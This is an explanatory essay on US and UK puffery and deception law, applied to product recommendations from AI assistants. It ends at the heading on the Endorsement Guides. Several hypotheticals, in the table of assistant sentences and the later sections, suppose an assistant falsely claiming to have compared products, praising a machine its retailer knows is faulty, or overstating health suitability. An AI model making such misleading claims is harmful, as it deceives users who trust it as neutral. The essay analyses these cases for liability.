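# When evaluative praise from an AI assistant becomes actionable deception

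## Why the law lets sellers boast, and what counts as deception

A salesman who tells a customer "This is one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy" has probably broken no law, even if three better machines stand on the same shelf. American lawyers call such talk puffery, meaning exaggerated or vague praise by a seller that the law treats as harmless because judges presume that reasonable buyers do not rely on it. Another customer might ask an AI assistant, a conversational system that runs on a language model, answers questions and recommends things, and get the same sentence in reply. This customer asked for advice and did not expect a sales pitch. Is the sentence still a lawful boast, or is it actionable, meaning that it can support a lawsuit or a regulator's case?

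The sentence is evaluative praise because it rates the machine as good without stating a fact that anyone could check. Whether such praise is legally deceptive depends as much on why the law excuses boasting as on the general test for deception. If judges excuse sellers because buyers know better than to trust them, the excuse hardly applies to a speaker whom buyers do trust.

### The three-part test for deception

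The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of its governing statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not define deception, and for decades the definition was spread across individual cases. FTC (1983) brought those cases together in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress from which two commissioners dissented. Lawyers still use it. FTC (2016) repeated the statement's test for deception in one sentence, and an outline of advertising law from the US advertisers' trade association (ANA, 2025) gave that test as the governing rule.

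A representation, omission or practice counts as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

"Likely" means that the FTC does not have to find anyone whom the claim actually fooled. The false claim can also be implied, meaning that people take a factual message from a statement that does not spell it out. For example, the makers of Listerine printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" on the label immediately before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats, and the FTC read the two together as a claim that Listerine could cure or prevent colds.

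The reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the audience the seller addresses. The FTC would judge the marketing of a cure to terminally ill people by how it affects an ordinary person in that group, and a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Sellers are not liable for every foolish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC took from a 1963 case. But a material practice is deceptive if it misleads even a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and if a statement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one.

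Materiality is often the easiest part to show. The FTC presumes that express claims, implied claims the seller intended, and claims about health or safety are material. Depending on the facts, it also presumes this of claims about the product's central characteristics.

Whether a claim counts as puffery depends on how reasonable consumers would understand it. The FTC wrote that it generally would not pursue "obviously exaggerated or puffing representations", which it defined as claims that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But consumers may take an exaggerated claim seriously. The seller of a television antenna called it an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The Commission answered that, alongside the seller's other gross exaggerations, the phrase would make consumers more inclined to believe the antenna was superior to its rivals.

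The FTC treats opinions similarly, and will generally not challenge a correctly stated opinion if consumers understand its source and limits. It considers an opinion actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis of the opinion, or if the listener reasonably hears it as a statement of fact. The FTC added in a footnote that it will generally treat an expert's opinion as a representation of fact, since consumers can generally rely on experts at common law. That footnote may matter more than the passage on puffing for an assistant that people consult as they would an expert.

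### Who may sue, and what they must prove

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so consumers cannot sue under it. The agency can ask a federal court for an injunction, and it does not have to prove actual injury to consumers (Fair, 2019) or intent to deceive.

Competitors can sue each other under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, over a false or misleading description of fact. Browne, Hale and Cosgrove (2012), in *Legal Tolerance toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense*, distinguish advertisements that are literally false from those that are literally true or ambiguous but still mislead. Literal falsity is the easiest case to make because courts then presume that the advertisement deceives, according to the law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). Otherwise the case depends on how consumers understand the advertisement, and the plaintiff usually needs a survey to show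 this. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2007), in *It Depends on What the Meaning of "False" is*, reports that most courts consider the share of customers misled to be substantial if it reaches 15 to 20 percent.

*The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) points out that every state also has a deceptive practices statute modeled on the FTC's, and most of these let consumers sue on their own behalf.

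The oldest way to challenge a seller's false statement is to sue for fraud, or deceit, under judge-made law. The buyer must generally prove that the seller knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, that the buyer justifiably relied on it, and that a loss followed. Tushnet contrasts this requirement of a guilty state of mind with modern consumer protection law, which generally imposes strict liability and relaxes the proof of reliance. A plaintiff suing for fraud would struggle to prove what a language model knew, and would have to look for a guilty state of mind in the company behind it. A case under Section 5 or a state statute can start from the text the model displayed.

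Defendants can argue puffery in all of these kinds of cases, and in some less obvious ones. In *The Resurrection of the Dodo*, a 1998 article on securities fraud, O'Hare also found this defense in warranty disputes and even in the sentencing of drug dealers, where a judge may ask whether a promise to supply a given quantity was only a boast.

### From inspection to disbelief

Ivan Preston, a professor of journalism and mass communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that judges had changed the reason for this defence without noticing what they lost. As Tushnet summarises his argument in *On Puffery*, the early cases involved one buyer facing one seller, and the buyer could not sue for fraud over a statement he could easily have checked. If he could not check it, the law gave him a remedy. Over time, judges replaced this with the rule that buyers regard certain claims as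 meaningless and reject them at the outset. Preston thought the new rule had lost its basis in fraud law and was especially unsuited to mass advertising, where no shopper can investigate more than a fraction of the claims.

Browne and colleagues trace the older reason as far back as a 1534 remark that the buyer of a horse had to look out for himself if the animal was tame and people had ridden it. In *Reynolds v. Palmer* (1884), the court held that a buyer with a practicable chance to inspect the goods must do so, however disagreeable or inconvenient, and cannot properly complain later if he did not.

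The newer reason is that buyers are presumed not to believe sales talk. In *Bishop v. Small*, a Maine case of 1874, the court dismissed most such talk as "too preposterous to believe". Thirteen years later, in *Kimball v. Bangs*, a buyer sued over a heating device that the seller had promised would heat without dirt, smell or smoke, at less than the cost of wood or coal. The Massachusetts court replied that men naturally overstate the value of what they sell, that "all men know this", and that a buyer has no right to rely on it. Anyone can check whether a heater smokes or how much its fuel costs, so the presumption was already protecting claims that look much like statements of fact. Browne and colleagues write that Oliver Wendell Holmes then removed the inspection requirement by holding that the same rule applied even when the property was far away and the buyer had not seen it.

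In 1853, three decades before *Reynolds v. Palmer*, a Massachusetts court declared that the whole world distrusts what sellers say about value. The change Preston described therefore looks more like a slow displacement than a turning point.

The two reasons for letting sellers boast call for different evidence. A witness can testify about whether a buyer had the chance to inspect the goods. Whether reasonable people believe a certain kind of talk is a psychological question, which judges have answered themselves. Preston (1996), in *The great American blow-up*, described the contradiction in a chapter title, "Puffery: Used Because It Works, Legalized Because It Doesn't". In a university news release, UW–Madison's *Ad regulators ignore deceptive spots, professor charges* (1999), Preston accused the FTC of a "don't ask, don't tell" policy, in which the agency doesn't ask consumers how they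 interpret such praise, and advertisers, who know, have good reason to keep quiet. He thought there was ample evidence, some of it from experiments, that consumers often read facts into the praise.

O'Hare finds that the doctrine rests on two assumptions from the maxim *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware". The first is that buyer and seller stand on an equal footing, with equal access to information, and the second is that the buyer has no reason to trust the seller. But courts have long let the buyer rely on the seller's opinion where trust is part of the relationship, as between lawyer and client or within a family.

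### Learned Hand and the vacuum cleaners

The classic statement of the newer reason comes from the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). Simmons had developed a vacuum cleaner that worked by water pressure, and it sold the whole venture, including patents, tools and finished machines, to Vulcan for $75,000. Vulcan complained of two kinds of false statement. The first was praise, including claims that the machine worked with "the greatest efficiency" and "was so simple that a child of six could use it" (Casebriefs, *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co*). The second was a statement that the machine had never been on the market. Witnesses testified that the cleaners had little or no value, and that Simmons's agents in the western states had already tried to sell some of them, without success.

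Judge Learned Hand, writing for the court in *Vulcan Metals* (1918), began by attacking the distinction between opinion and fact, the usual basis for the defence. He wrote that "an opinion is a fact, and it may be a very relevant fact." Anyone who voices an opinion asserts that he holds it, so a rule that excuses a consciously false opinion excuses a consciously false statement of fact. The Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991).

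For Hand, the relation between the parties was central. Where the buyer may reasonably rely on the seller's opinion, "it is no excuse to give a false one", so much depends on whether the two stand "on an equality". Hand's example is a chemist who gives an opinion about the properties of a compound. The law need not protect a listener who is also a chemist and has had every opportunity to examine the compound, but a court should treat the same opinion very differently when the listener is a layman.

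Hand then wrote the famous line, "There are some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously." He reasoned that neither side usually believes what the seller says about his own opinions, and that each knows this. He compared such praise to the claims of campaign managers before an election. But he conceded that it does "induce a compliant temper in the buyer", though by a subtler process than belief.

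Because the buyer had had "full opportunity to examine the cleaner and to test it out", Hand treated the parties as equals and held that the praise was not actionable, even if Simmons knew it was false. (The FTC's later position, that an opinion is actionable when the speaker does not honestly hold it, is stricter on its face.) Hand cautioned that "As between manufacturer and customer, it may not be so." The rule did not protect the statement that the machine had never been on sale, and the court ordered a new trial on it. A clause in the contract of sale contradicted that statement, but two of the three judges thought a reader might miss a recital placed there.

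So the decision rests on the older reason, the buyer's chance to inspect, while its best-known line, about what "no sensible man" believes, expresses the newer one. Writers who quote only that line omit the condition that the buyer could inspect. With that condition, the opinion is an awkward precedent for anyone defending an AI assistant, because a person who asks an assistant to pick a vacuum cleaner hasn't tested any, and is much more like the layman dealing with a chemist than the purchaser of a going business.

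That reading extends Hand's opinion somewhat beyond the case. The suit was for deceit between two companies, and the chemist was only an illustration; the 1918 decision did not depend on it. The illustration also concerned unequal knowledge, whereas an assistant may also appear to have no interest in the sale. The opinion is good authority for asking who is speaking to whom, but it gives little support for any particular answer.

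### Tushnet's rival account

Tushnet thinks the argument about belief misdescribes what courts do. Puffery is supposedly about claims that consumers ignore, Tushnet writes, but it "is in fact a concept about things courts ignore and won't rule on". The best support for this view is that courts neither require nor allow evidence of how consumers react to a claim they have classed as puffery, though such evidence would matter if the doctrine depended on what consumers believe. Hoffman likewise describes judges who look at the words, ask whether anyone could prove them false, and assume that consumers rely on specific assertions and disregard general ones.

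In 1977 the FTC ordered C&H Sugar not to call its sugar superior to other granulated sugar without substantiation. In 1995 C&H asked the agency to loosen the order, arguing that its competitors could make unsubstantiated boasts while it could not answer with lines such as "C&H tastes best". The FTC agreed and modified the order. Tushnet observes that if C&H needed puffery to compete, then puffery was affecting what people bought.

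Tushnet would keep the puffery defence but limit it to claims that are too hard to prove true or false in court. Judges are well qualified to identify these claims, which should arguably stay out of court even where evidence shows that they sway buyers. For other claims, courts should ask what factual message a substantial number of consumers receive, and whether it is false. Exaggeration would no longer be a separate defence. Vagueness alone would not be enough either, because a vague word can have several definite meanings to different people, as the FTC found when it asked consumers what "green" told them about a product.

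One of Tushnet's examples shows how a judge can go wrong by excusing a claim because the buyer did not understand it. A federal court in California held that "1080p", a technical standard for television pictures, was puffery when applied to a Mitsubishi set. The court reasoned that the buyer did not understand the term and had only wanted a top-of-the-line television. But the term has an exact meaning, and an engineer can test whether a set meets the standard. People act on specifications they could not explain, much as they take medicines without knowing how they work.

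This account describes what judges do persuasively, but it fits the FTC's stated policy less well. Under the 1983 Statement, whether a claim is deceptive depends on how consumers understand it, and the reasoning in the "electronic miracle" ruling was at least based on that understanding.

The accounts give different results for the assistant's sentence about the vacuum cleaner. If puffery covers what nobody believes, a speaker whom people do believe loses the protection, and words that are harmless from a salesman can be deceptive from an assistant. If puffery covers what nobody can test, the change of speaker makes no difference by itself, because "one of the best" is as untestable from an assistant as from a salesman. But a speaker who seems to be giving neutral advice also implies things that a court can test, such as that no seller has paid for the recommendation or that it rests on some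 comparison. Tushnet makes this argument about people who are paid to praise clothes on social media. Nobody can falsify "these clothes are so cool", but the payment is a fact, and the FTC requires the speaker to disclose it where the audience would otherwise take the praise for unpaid opinion.

### Exaggeration in EU and UK law

Article 5(3) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 allows exaggerated statements, and statements not meant literally, as a common and legitimate advertising practice. This allowance directly follows a rule protecting groups who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, so the Directive also protects credulous people, whom Hand would have let suffer.

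The United Kingdom carried the allowance into its Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008, which the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced. The advertising industry's own code also permits obvious exaggeration that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, provided it does not materially mislead. The Directive's wording concerns advertising practice, and it is open to argument whether an assistant's reply to a request for advice counts as advertising. A company that relied on the allowance might first have to admit that its assistant was selling.

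### The order of the judgement

A judgement on an assistant's praise can proceed in this order:

1. Sort the words into boast, opinion and factual claim. An objective claim needs a reasonable basis, meaning evidence that the speaker holds before making it, whether a salesman or an assistant delivers it.
2. Ask whether the speaker seems to have no stake in the sale, since the excuse for boasting assumes a listener who knows that the speaker is selling.
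3. Establish whether the company presents the assistant as neutral, and whether users see it that way.
4. Measure what people take from the praise.
5. Look for an undisclosed connection, a payment or other tie to the seller that the audience would want to know about, and test whether a label cures the problem.
6. Where nobody has paid, check whether the praise rests on anything.
7. Decide who answers for it: the retailer, the developer of the model, or the brand that gained the sale.

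The question of whether assistants need a stricter standard than advertisements comes after these steps, because the answer depends on how many misleading recommendations the existing rules already cover.

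## Sort the praise into boast, opinion and factual claim

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for a light vacuum cleaner and it replies, "You'll adore this one. It's a better machine than its rivals, and it weighs six pounds." "You'll adore this one" is a boast, "better" is an opinion, and the weight is a factual claim that anyone with a scale can check. Only the claim about weight clearly needs a reasonable basis. But the shopper reads the claims together and may well conclude that the machine is better because it is light.

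American courts have no standard definition of puffery. Browne and colleagues collect several that differ in wording and precision, but most judges look for whether the words contain anything verifiable. The most instructive cases are those where a few added words, or a different setting, changed whether a phrase counted as puffery.

### "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza."

Pizza Hut sued Papa John's under the Lanham Act in 1998 over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury found the slogan false or misleading, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the judgment. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), Judge Grady Jolly wrote for the court that puffery comes in at least two forms. One is an exaggerated boast that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on. The other is a general claim to be better than comparable products,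 so vague that buyers can take it as mere opinion.

The law excuses boasts and opinions for different reasons. It excuses a boast like "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe", a slogan Jolly cites from an earlier case, because nobody believes it. A buyer could easily believe an opinion like "Better pizza", and the law excuses it only because it makes no definite claim.

Jolly found nothing measurable in either half of the slogan. He reasoned that "without further description", what makes one ingredient better than another is a matter of taste, and that combining the two opinions did not make the slogan a factual claim. He also listed competitors' slogans, including Pizza Hut's own "The Best Pizza Under One Roof".

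Papa John's, however, had also described its ingredients. One set of advertisements contrasted its "fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes" with the remanufactured paste its competitors used. Another contrasted its filtered water with "whatever comes out of the tap", and its slow-rising dough with dough that was frozen or made the same day. The slogan came at or near the end of each advertisement. Pizza Hut conceded that all of this was true but complained that none of it made a better pizza. It had evidence that people said they preferred fresh dough to frozen but could not tell the two apart in taste tests.

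Jolly held that the slogan was no longer mere opinion in those advertisements. A reasonable consumer would take it to mean that the tomatoes, dough and water made the pizza better. Papa John's had "given definition to the word 'better'", and the resulting claim was misleading even though every stated fact was correct.

Pizza Hut still lost because it could not prove materiality. Since the advertisements were literally true, it had to show that their misleading message tended to affect what people bought. The trial judge had excluded Pizza Hut's survey about the slogan on the pizza box, and two more surveys concerned taste-test advertisements that the jury had cleared. That left Papa John's own tracking study, in which 48 percent of respondents believed that the chain had better ingredients than other national chains. The study did not show whether they believed this because of the advertisements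 or because they had eaten the pizza. The court also did not accept that the misleading comparisons had permanently tainted the slogan, since by its count only 31 of the 278 advertisements in the case paired the two.

An assistant that recommends a product usually gives reasons, so its claim that the product is "better" will tend to resemble the slogan in the sauce advertisements more than the slogan on the box. The praise can mislead even when the reasons are true. If an assistant calls a vacuum cleaner better because of its "cyclonic airflow", and the airflow makes no difference to how well it cleans, the praise misleads in the same way as the claim about filtered water did.

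A regulator such as the FTC can often presume materiality, so it might not have needed the evidence that Pizza Hut lacked. A competitor suing over an assistant's answers could find materiality even harder to prove than Pizza Hut did, because users do not all see the same words.

### "America's Favorite Pasta"

The American Italian Pasta Company bought the Mueller's brand in 2000 and printed "America's Favorite Pasta" on the packets, and a rival, New World Pasta, objected. Both companies agreed that Barilla sold the most dried pasta in the United States and that American Italian's brands were regional, so the slogan was false if "favorite" meant best-selling.

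In *American Italian Pasta Company v. New World Pasta Company*, Judge Riley (2004) asked whether the phrase gave a benchmark, meaning a standard for checking whether it was true. Riley consulted a 1961 dictionary, which defined "favorite" as markedly popular and "popular" as well liked or admired. Neither definition supplies a number, a percentage or a rank. Sales would not provide a benchmark either, because someone may like beef tenderloin best but rarely buy it because of the price. Riley reasoned that the phrase did not even imply that Mueller's was sold nationally, since a restaurant chain found in only a few states might be the country's favourite.

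The packets also carried some facts, such as "Made from 100% Semolina", and invited shoppers to "taste why" Mueller's was the favourite. This looks rather like the pizza advertisements. Riley answered that the checkable facts were accurate, were surrounded by vaguer praise, and gave no method for measuring which brand was the favourite. New World had based its case on sales and geography, whereas Pizza Hut had argued that the reasons given in the advertisements were irrelevant. That explains some, but perhaps not all, of the difference between the results.

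New World also surveyed consumers and found that 33 percent took the slogan to mean that Mueller's was the number one brand, while 50 percent took it to mean that Mueller's was a national brand. Both beliefs were false. Both percentages are well above the share that most courts treat as substantial, although the opinion mentions no control group.

Riley refused to let the survey determine the slogan's meaning. He followed a Seventh Circuit case about the phrase "1st Choice of Doctors", which consumers had taken to mean a majority of doctors. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2012), Judge Frank Easterbrook held that the phrase unambiguously meant only that more doctors preferred the product than preferred its competitor, and he would not let a survey change that meaning. Riley feared that an advertiser that had chosen its words carefully could be "blind-sided" by a meaning it never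 intended and the plain language did not support. Companies might then drop useful claims from their packaging. In his view, the Lanham Act protects people against false statements but not against misunderstood ones.

This concern for predictability suits printed packaging better than conversation. The pasta company chose three words and put them on millions of boxes. A company running an assistant does not choose the sentence each user receives, so there is less careful drafting to protect. It could reply that it needs the protection more because it cannot check every sentence beforehand.

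Riley wrote in a footnote that the result might have been different if the company had named a specific person or an identifiable group. Saying that Mueller's is the favourite pasta of Judge Michael Melloy, who sat on the panel, is a factual claim, because anyone could ask him. The footnote may matter more for assistants than the main ruling, because advertisers address "America", while an assistant often talks about runners, people with small kitchens, or the user.

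### Half the mowing, and a television's resolution

*Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co* (1997) was a dispute between turf growers about a grass called Bonsai. The trial judge dismissed the sellers' advertising phrases "Less is More" and "50% Less Mowing" as puffery. On appeal, Judge Brunetti agreed about the first phrase but reversed on the second, because a specific, measurable claim of superiority based on product testing is not puffery, even if the advertisement names no competitor.

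The sellers had cited "tests conducted by our research farm". According to their rivals, those tests covered only the first spring after a fall planting, when young Bonsai starts growing about a month later than similar grasses. An expert for the rivals reviewed six other comparisons and found no significant difference in how much grass the mower cut, except in two results that he attributed to other causes.

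The rule Brunetti applied makes such a claim easier to attack. A challenger must prove a bare claim of superiority false, but if the claim relies on tests, need only show that the tests do not establish it. The rule also left another Bonsai advertisement open to challenge, because it said the grass had "tested best" in an "independent comparison test". "Best" alone would have been hard to sue over. The appeals court sent these claims back for trial without finding them false.

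Browne and colleagues describe a similar pair of claims about lamps for home movies. "Far brighter than any lamp ever before offered" was puffery, but "35,000 candle power and 10-hour life" gave a competitor a potential case. Hedging a number may not protect the seller. A buyer whose LED bulbs burned out sued the manufacturer, Cree, over the claim that they lasted "up to 25 times longer" than an ordinary bulb. Cree argued that "up to" made this puffery, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a federal court in California refused to dismiss the suit.

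Technical terms raise a different difficulty, because a buyer may rely on one without being able to define it. David Date bought a Sony television sold as "1080p", plugged in his computer, and found that the set would not accept a 1080p signal from it. The set could receive 1080p only through its antenna, and he alleged that no broadcaster was transmitting it. Sony and the shop answered that the term described the screen, not the inputs. They also compared it to puffery such as "Premium Quality".

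In 2010, Judge Paul Borman of the Eastern District of Michigan let *Date v. Sony Electronics, Incorporated et al* go on. He had to assume at that stage that Date's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Sony deceived anyone. Borman distinguished the California decision that had treated "1080p" as puffery on a Mitsubishi set. The judge in that case had fuller evidence, and the buyer had seen no marketing and did not care what the inputs could accept. Date said he had studied the specifications and paid extra for them. Tushnet notes that, in an earlier ruling in the same case, the court thought it significant that Sony had printed the term on a specification sheet for consumers. An assistant that recites specifications in answer to a shopper's question gives them to a similar reader for a similar purpose.

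### Sugar that is all the same

In 1975 C&H Sugar ran radio commercials that purported to be interviews with supermarket shoppers. One woman said she always bought C&H because it was "the finest quality sugar that I can find". By the courts' tests this sounds like an opinion. But in its complaint, printed in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1977), the FTC treated the commercials as claiming that C&H was different from other granulated sugars and superior in quality and purity. The agency alleged that this was false because, for ordinary uses, all granulated sugar is the same, 99.9 percent sucrose.

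C&H settled without admitting that it had broken the law. Under the order, it could claim superiority only for a use it named, and only if it already had evidence that consumers would notice the difference or benefit from it.

"Finest" is vague, but it implies that the products differ. If they don't, the praise is wrong on any reading that concerns the product itself. An assistant makes this mistake if it calls one brand of plain white sugar the highest quality, however loosely it words the compliment.

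The FTC relaxed the order in 1995. C&H had told the agency that its share of the Minneapolis market fell from about 32 percent to 18 percent after a competitor, American Crystal, began advertising its own sugar as superior, and that American Crystal's share rose to 55 percent. These figures came from a C&H executive. Commissioner Roscoe Starek agreed with relaxing the order but called the evidence of competitive harm "selective and flimsy". The figures suggest that empty praise helps sell sugar, but they can't establish how well it works.

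The new order, in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1995), requires evidence only for objective differences in health, safety, nutritional quality or purity, so C&H may say its sugar tastes best. A footnote lists what the agency generally means by puffery: claims that ordinary consumers do not take literally, opinions not presented as fact, claims about subjective matters such as taste and smell, and exaggerations that nobody can measure objectively.

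The agency also recalled its advice to the tyre maker Firestone. "Quality you can trust" was too general to need proof, but the company did need proof for a claim that tests showed its tyres were 30 percent less likely to blow out, and for "the indestructible tire". The agency treated "indestructible" as a claim about a specific characteristic that someone could verify, even though the word looks like hyperbole.

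### Ten sentences from an assistant

The table applies these tests from the cases to sentences an assistant might produce. Its classifications are not court rulings, and they are based only on the words, not on who the user thinks is speaking.

| Sentence | Sorts as | Reason, and what would change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Great choice!" | Opinion, close to a boast | It gives no measure. If the user has just asked whether the product meets a stated need, it means "yes". |
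| "You'll absolutely love it." | Boast | It predicts a feeling and names no quality. Adding "because it's silent" would add a factual claim. |
| "This is one of the best vacuum cleaners you can buy." | Opinion | This is the vague superiority that Jolly describes. "Tested best" would be a factual claim. |
| "It's the best under $100." | Part fact, part opinion | Anyone can check the price. "Best" needs a measure, such as suction or battery life. |
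| "It's the favourite among marathon runners." | Factual claim | Riley suggests that an identifiable group may be enough. "Everyone's favourite" would probably be puffery. |
| "These shoes are perfect for your bad knee." | Factual claim inside an exaggeration | Without "perfect", the sentence still tells the user that the shoes suit the knee. |
| "It picks up 30% more pet hair than rival models." | Factual claim | The number is measurable, and the sentence need not name a rival. |
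| "I compared the leading models, and this one came out on top." | Two factual claims | One is that a comparison took place, and the other is that this product did best in it. |
| "It's the better machine because it has a sealed filter." | Opinion that the reason turns into a factual claim | The filter may exist and the sentence still mislead, if the filter does nothing to make the machine better. |
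| "This one is my personal favourite." | Unclear | Anyone can ask a judge about his favourite pasta. Asking a language model again only produces more text. |

A company is most likely to misjudge the sentence about the knee. The user has disclosed a medical problem, so the reply implies at least that the shoes will not make it worse. The FTC would presume that this claim is material because it concerns health. A lawyer used to slogans might miss the claim because "perfect" is a stock word of praise.

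"I compared the leading models" is closer to "tested best" than to "best". If no comparison took place, the sentence is literally false, and the plaintiff does not have to meet the burden of proof that Pizza Hut failed to meet. If one did, a challenger can still argue that it was too weak to support the ranking.

The "personal favourite" is hard to classify because a court would first have to decide what the phrase means. Users might take it as a figure of speech, or they might think the assistant has some experience of the product.

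### How the question supplies the measure

In *Don Daugherty v. Sony Electronics, Inc., et al*, a 2006 Tennessee case, Judge Charles Susano asked how anyone could measure whether a product was "superior". A DVD player might have better sound than its competitors but worse mechanics. Susano did not think a jury should speculate about which quality the company meant.

In a conversation, a jury may not have to decide what "superior" refers to, because the user's question can show it. If a user asks which of two players has the better sound and the assistant replies that the second is superior, the reply is about sound, and someone could test it.

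The same reasoning applies to vaguer praise, such as "perfect for you", which would be puffery on a poster. Suppose a user writes, "I need a vacuum cleaner under $100 that weighs less than eight pounds and works on thick carpet. Is this one any good?" If the assistant replies, "It's perfect for you!", it is claiming that the machine meets all three conditions. The user can check this with a price list, a scale and a trial on thick carpet.

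The cases give this reading some support. Jolly quoted an earlier decision warning judges not to be quick to call a vague phrase puffery when its context may make it more specific. Browne and colleagues discuss a detergent that Procter & Gamble advertised with the line "Whiter is not possible". The company defended the line as puffery, but dropped that defence of a version that began "Compare with your detergent". The company had studies making that comparison, and the court held that a claim inviting people to check it was specific and measurable.

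In these cases, though, the seller supplied the context. Using a user's question to interpret a company's answer goes a step further, and the company may object that it did not write the question. That objection is weak when the assistant has plainly answered what the user asked. If a customer asks whether a bowl is dishwasher-safe and a shop assistant says "Absolutely!", that answer is a factual claim, however casual it sounds.

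For praise in the reply to count as a factual claim, the user's question has to contain a measure. "What would be a nice present for my father?" contains none, so "a great choice" is still an opinion. Long conversations are harder to judge. Suppose the user mentioned a nut allergy twenty messages ago and the assistant now calls a cake mix "perfect". A user who has seen the assistant remember other details may reasonably assume that it remembered the allergy, but a court would have to decide how far back the context goes.

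### Where the sorting goes wrong

The pasta case shows the risk of using a dictionary to sort claims. "Favorite" may well be like "green", Tushnet's example of a vague word with several definite meanings, and a survey could find out. In the FTC's research on "green" and "eco-friendly", 61 percent of consumers took such claims to mean that a product was made from recycled materials, and 27 percent that it had no negative effect on the environment. A judge relying on a dictionary might have missed these meanings and called "green" puffery. The FTC told marketers not to use these claims without qualification, because they probably could not prove every reasonable reading.

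Sorting also rewards vague answers over useful ones. Browne and colleagues note that companies win with the puffery defence when nobody can prove their boasts, while a company with real evidence has to give up the defence and argue about the evidence. A 2022 article in the National Law Review advises companies that more specific claims need more objective evidence. A cautious company could follow this sensible advice by tuning its assistant to be warm and vague. "You'll love it" carries little legal risk, but it is far less useful to the person choosing than "It came second in two of the three tests I found, and the battery is poor", which needs evidence for every clause.

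Boasts also need to be distinguished from opinions, because the FTC can act against a dishonest opinion. Courts in Lanham Act cases can often treat the two alike, since they excuse both. But an FTC case can depend on whether "one of the best" is a boast or an opinion. The words alone will not always show which it is, because that depends partly on who is speaking.

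## Ask whether the speaker seems to have no stake

If a salesman on commission and a neighbour both call a vacuum cleaner "one of the best you can buy", a sensible shopper gives more weight to the neighbour, who earns nothing from the sale. American fraud law draws much the same distinction, and regulators in the United States and Australia have acted against comparison sites that seemed neutral but took payment from sellers for prominent placement.

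### Opinions from the other side of a deal

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. The Institute is a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it does not bind them.

Section 542 deals with opinions from an adverse party, meaning the other side of a deal. A buyer generally cannot sue for fraud over a seller's opinion, even a dishonest one, because the buyer was not justified in relying on it. But if the opinion concerns something material, the buyer may rely on a seller who:

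- claims special knowledge that the buyer lacks
- stands in a relationship of trust with the buyer
- has set out to win the buyer's confidence and succeeded
- has some other special reason to expect that the buyer will rely on the opinion.

Under Section 543, a listener may rely on a dishonest opinion if he reasonably believes that the speaker is disinterested and if it is material that such a person holds the opinion. Because the test depends on the listener's reasonable belief, an adviser cannot escape liability by revealing at trial that the seller was secretly paying him.

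A retailer's assistant represents the seller, so a court would probably start with section 542 and ask whether an exception applies. One might apply if the retailer advertised the assistant as an expert on its whole range, or if the assistant spent ten minutes asking friendly questions about the user's carpets and pets, which looks much like winning someone's confidence. Section 543 is a better fit for a general assistant from a company that sells no vacuum cleaners.

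Courts do sometimes protect people who rely on the other side. In *Westby v. Gorsuch* (2002), a man had sold a *Titanic* survivor's inspection card to an antique dealer, who resold it for a large profit. The dealer's interests were plainly opposed to the seller's, but the dealer was also the one who knew antiques. The seller sued for misrepresentation and won part of the profit. The dealer argued on appeal that the evidence did not show justifiable reliance, but the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

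Both sections of the Restatement apply only to fraud, so they do not cover an adviser who honestly recommends a bad vacuum cleaner, however neutral he seems. A company could also use the word "reasonably" in section 543 to argue that any reasonable person would expect a free assistant to have a commercial purpose. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), a history of this part of fraud law, criticises that kind of defence. It argues that judges came to equate justifiable reliance with reasonable reliance by mistake, and that a fraudster can now escape by persuading a court that a reasonable person would have seen through him. Under the older rule, a victim whose beliefs were unreasonable could usually go on to prove that the fraudster had deliberately exploited them.

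### "A most desirable tenant"

A speaker with an obvious stake can still be liable for an opinion if he knows much more than the listener. In *Smith v. Land and House Property*, an 1884 English case, the owners of a hotel advertised it for auction as let to Frederick Fleck, "a most desirable tenant". According to isurv's *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation*, Fleck had paid the spring rent "in driblets under pressure" and still owed the midsummer rent at the time of the auction. He later went into liquidation.

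The owners sued to enforce the sale and argued that the description was only their opinion. According to the legal website legalguide.ie, the Court of Appeal held that it was a misrepresentation of fact and refused to enforce the contract, although nobody had proved fraud. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when both sides know the facts equally well, what one tells the other is often only opinion, but when one side knows them better, its opinion often implies that it knows facts that justify that opinion.

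"Desirable" is about as vague as "excellent choice". The court still took it to imply that nothing had happened to suggest Fleck was a bad tenant. Someone could check that claim against the rent book.

Suppose a retailer's records show that a third of buyers return a certain vacuum cleaner with a broken motor, and the retailer's assistant calls the machine "a wonderfully dependable choice". The retailer is in much the same position as the hotel's owners, because it has records the shopper cannot see. The developer of a general assistant usually has no such records, so a plaintiff would have to argue about what the model found when it searched or what its training data contained. Either is much harder to establish than unpaid rent.

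Section 539 of the Restatement has a similar rule. It adds that whether the listener believes the speaker has an adverse interest is important in deciding if the listener may read facts into an opinion. A listener therefore has the best reason to read facts into praise when the speaker seems both well informed and indifferent to the sale, and a user may well see an assistant that way.

### The Endorsement Guides

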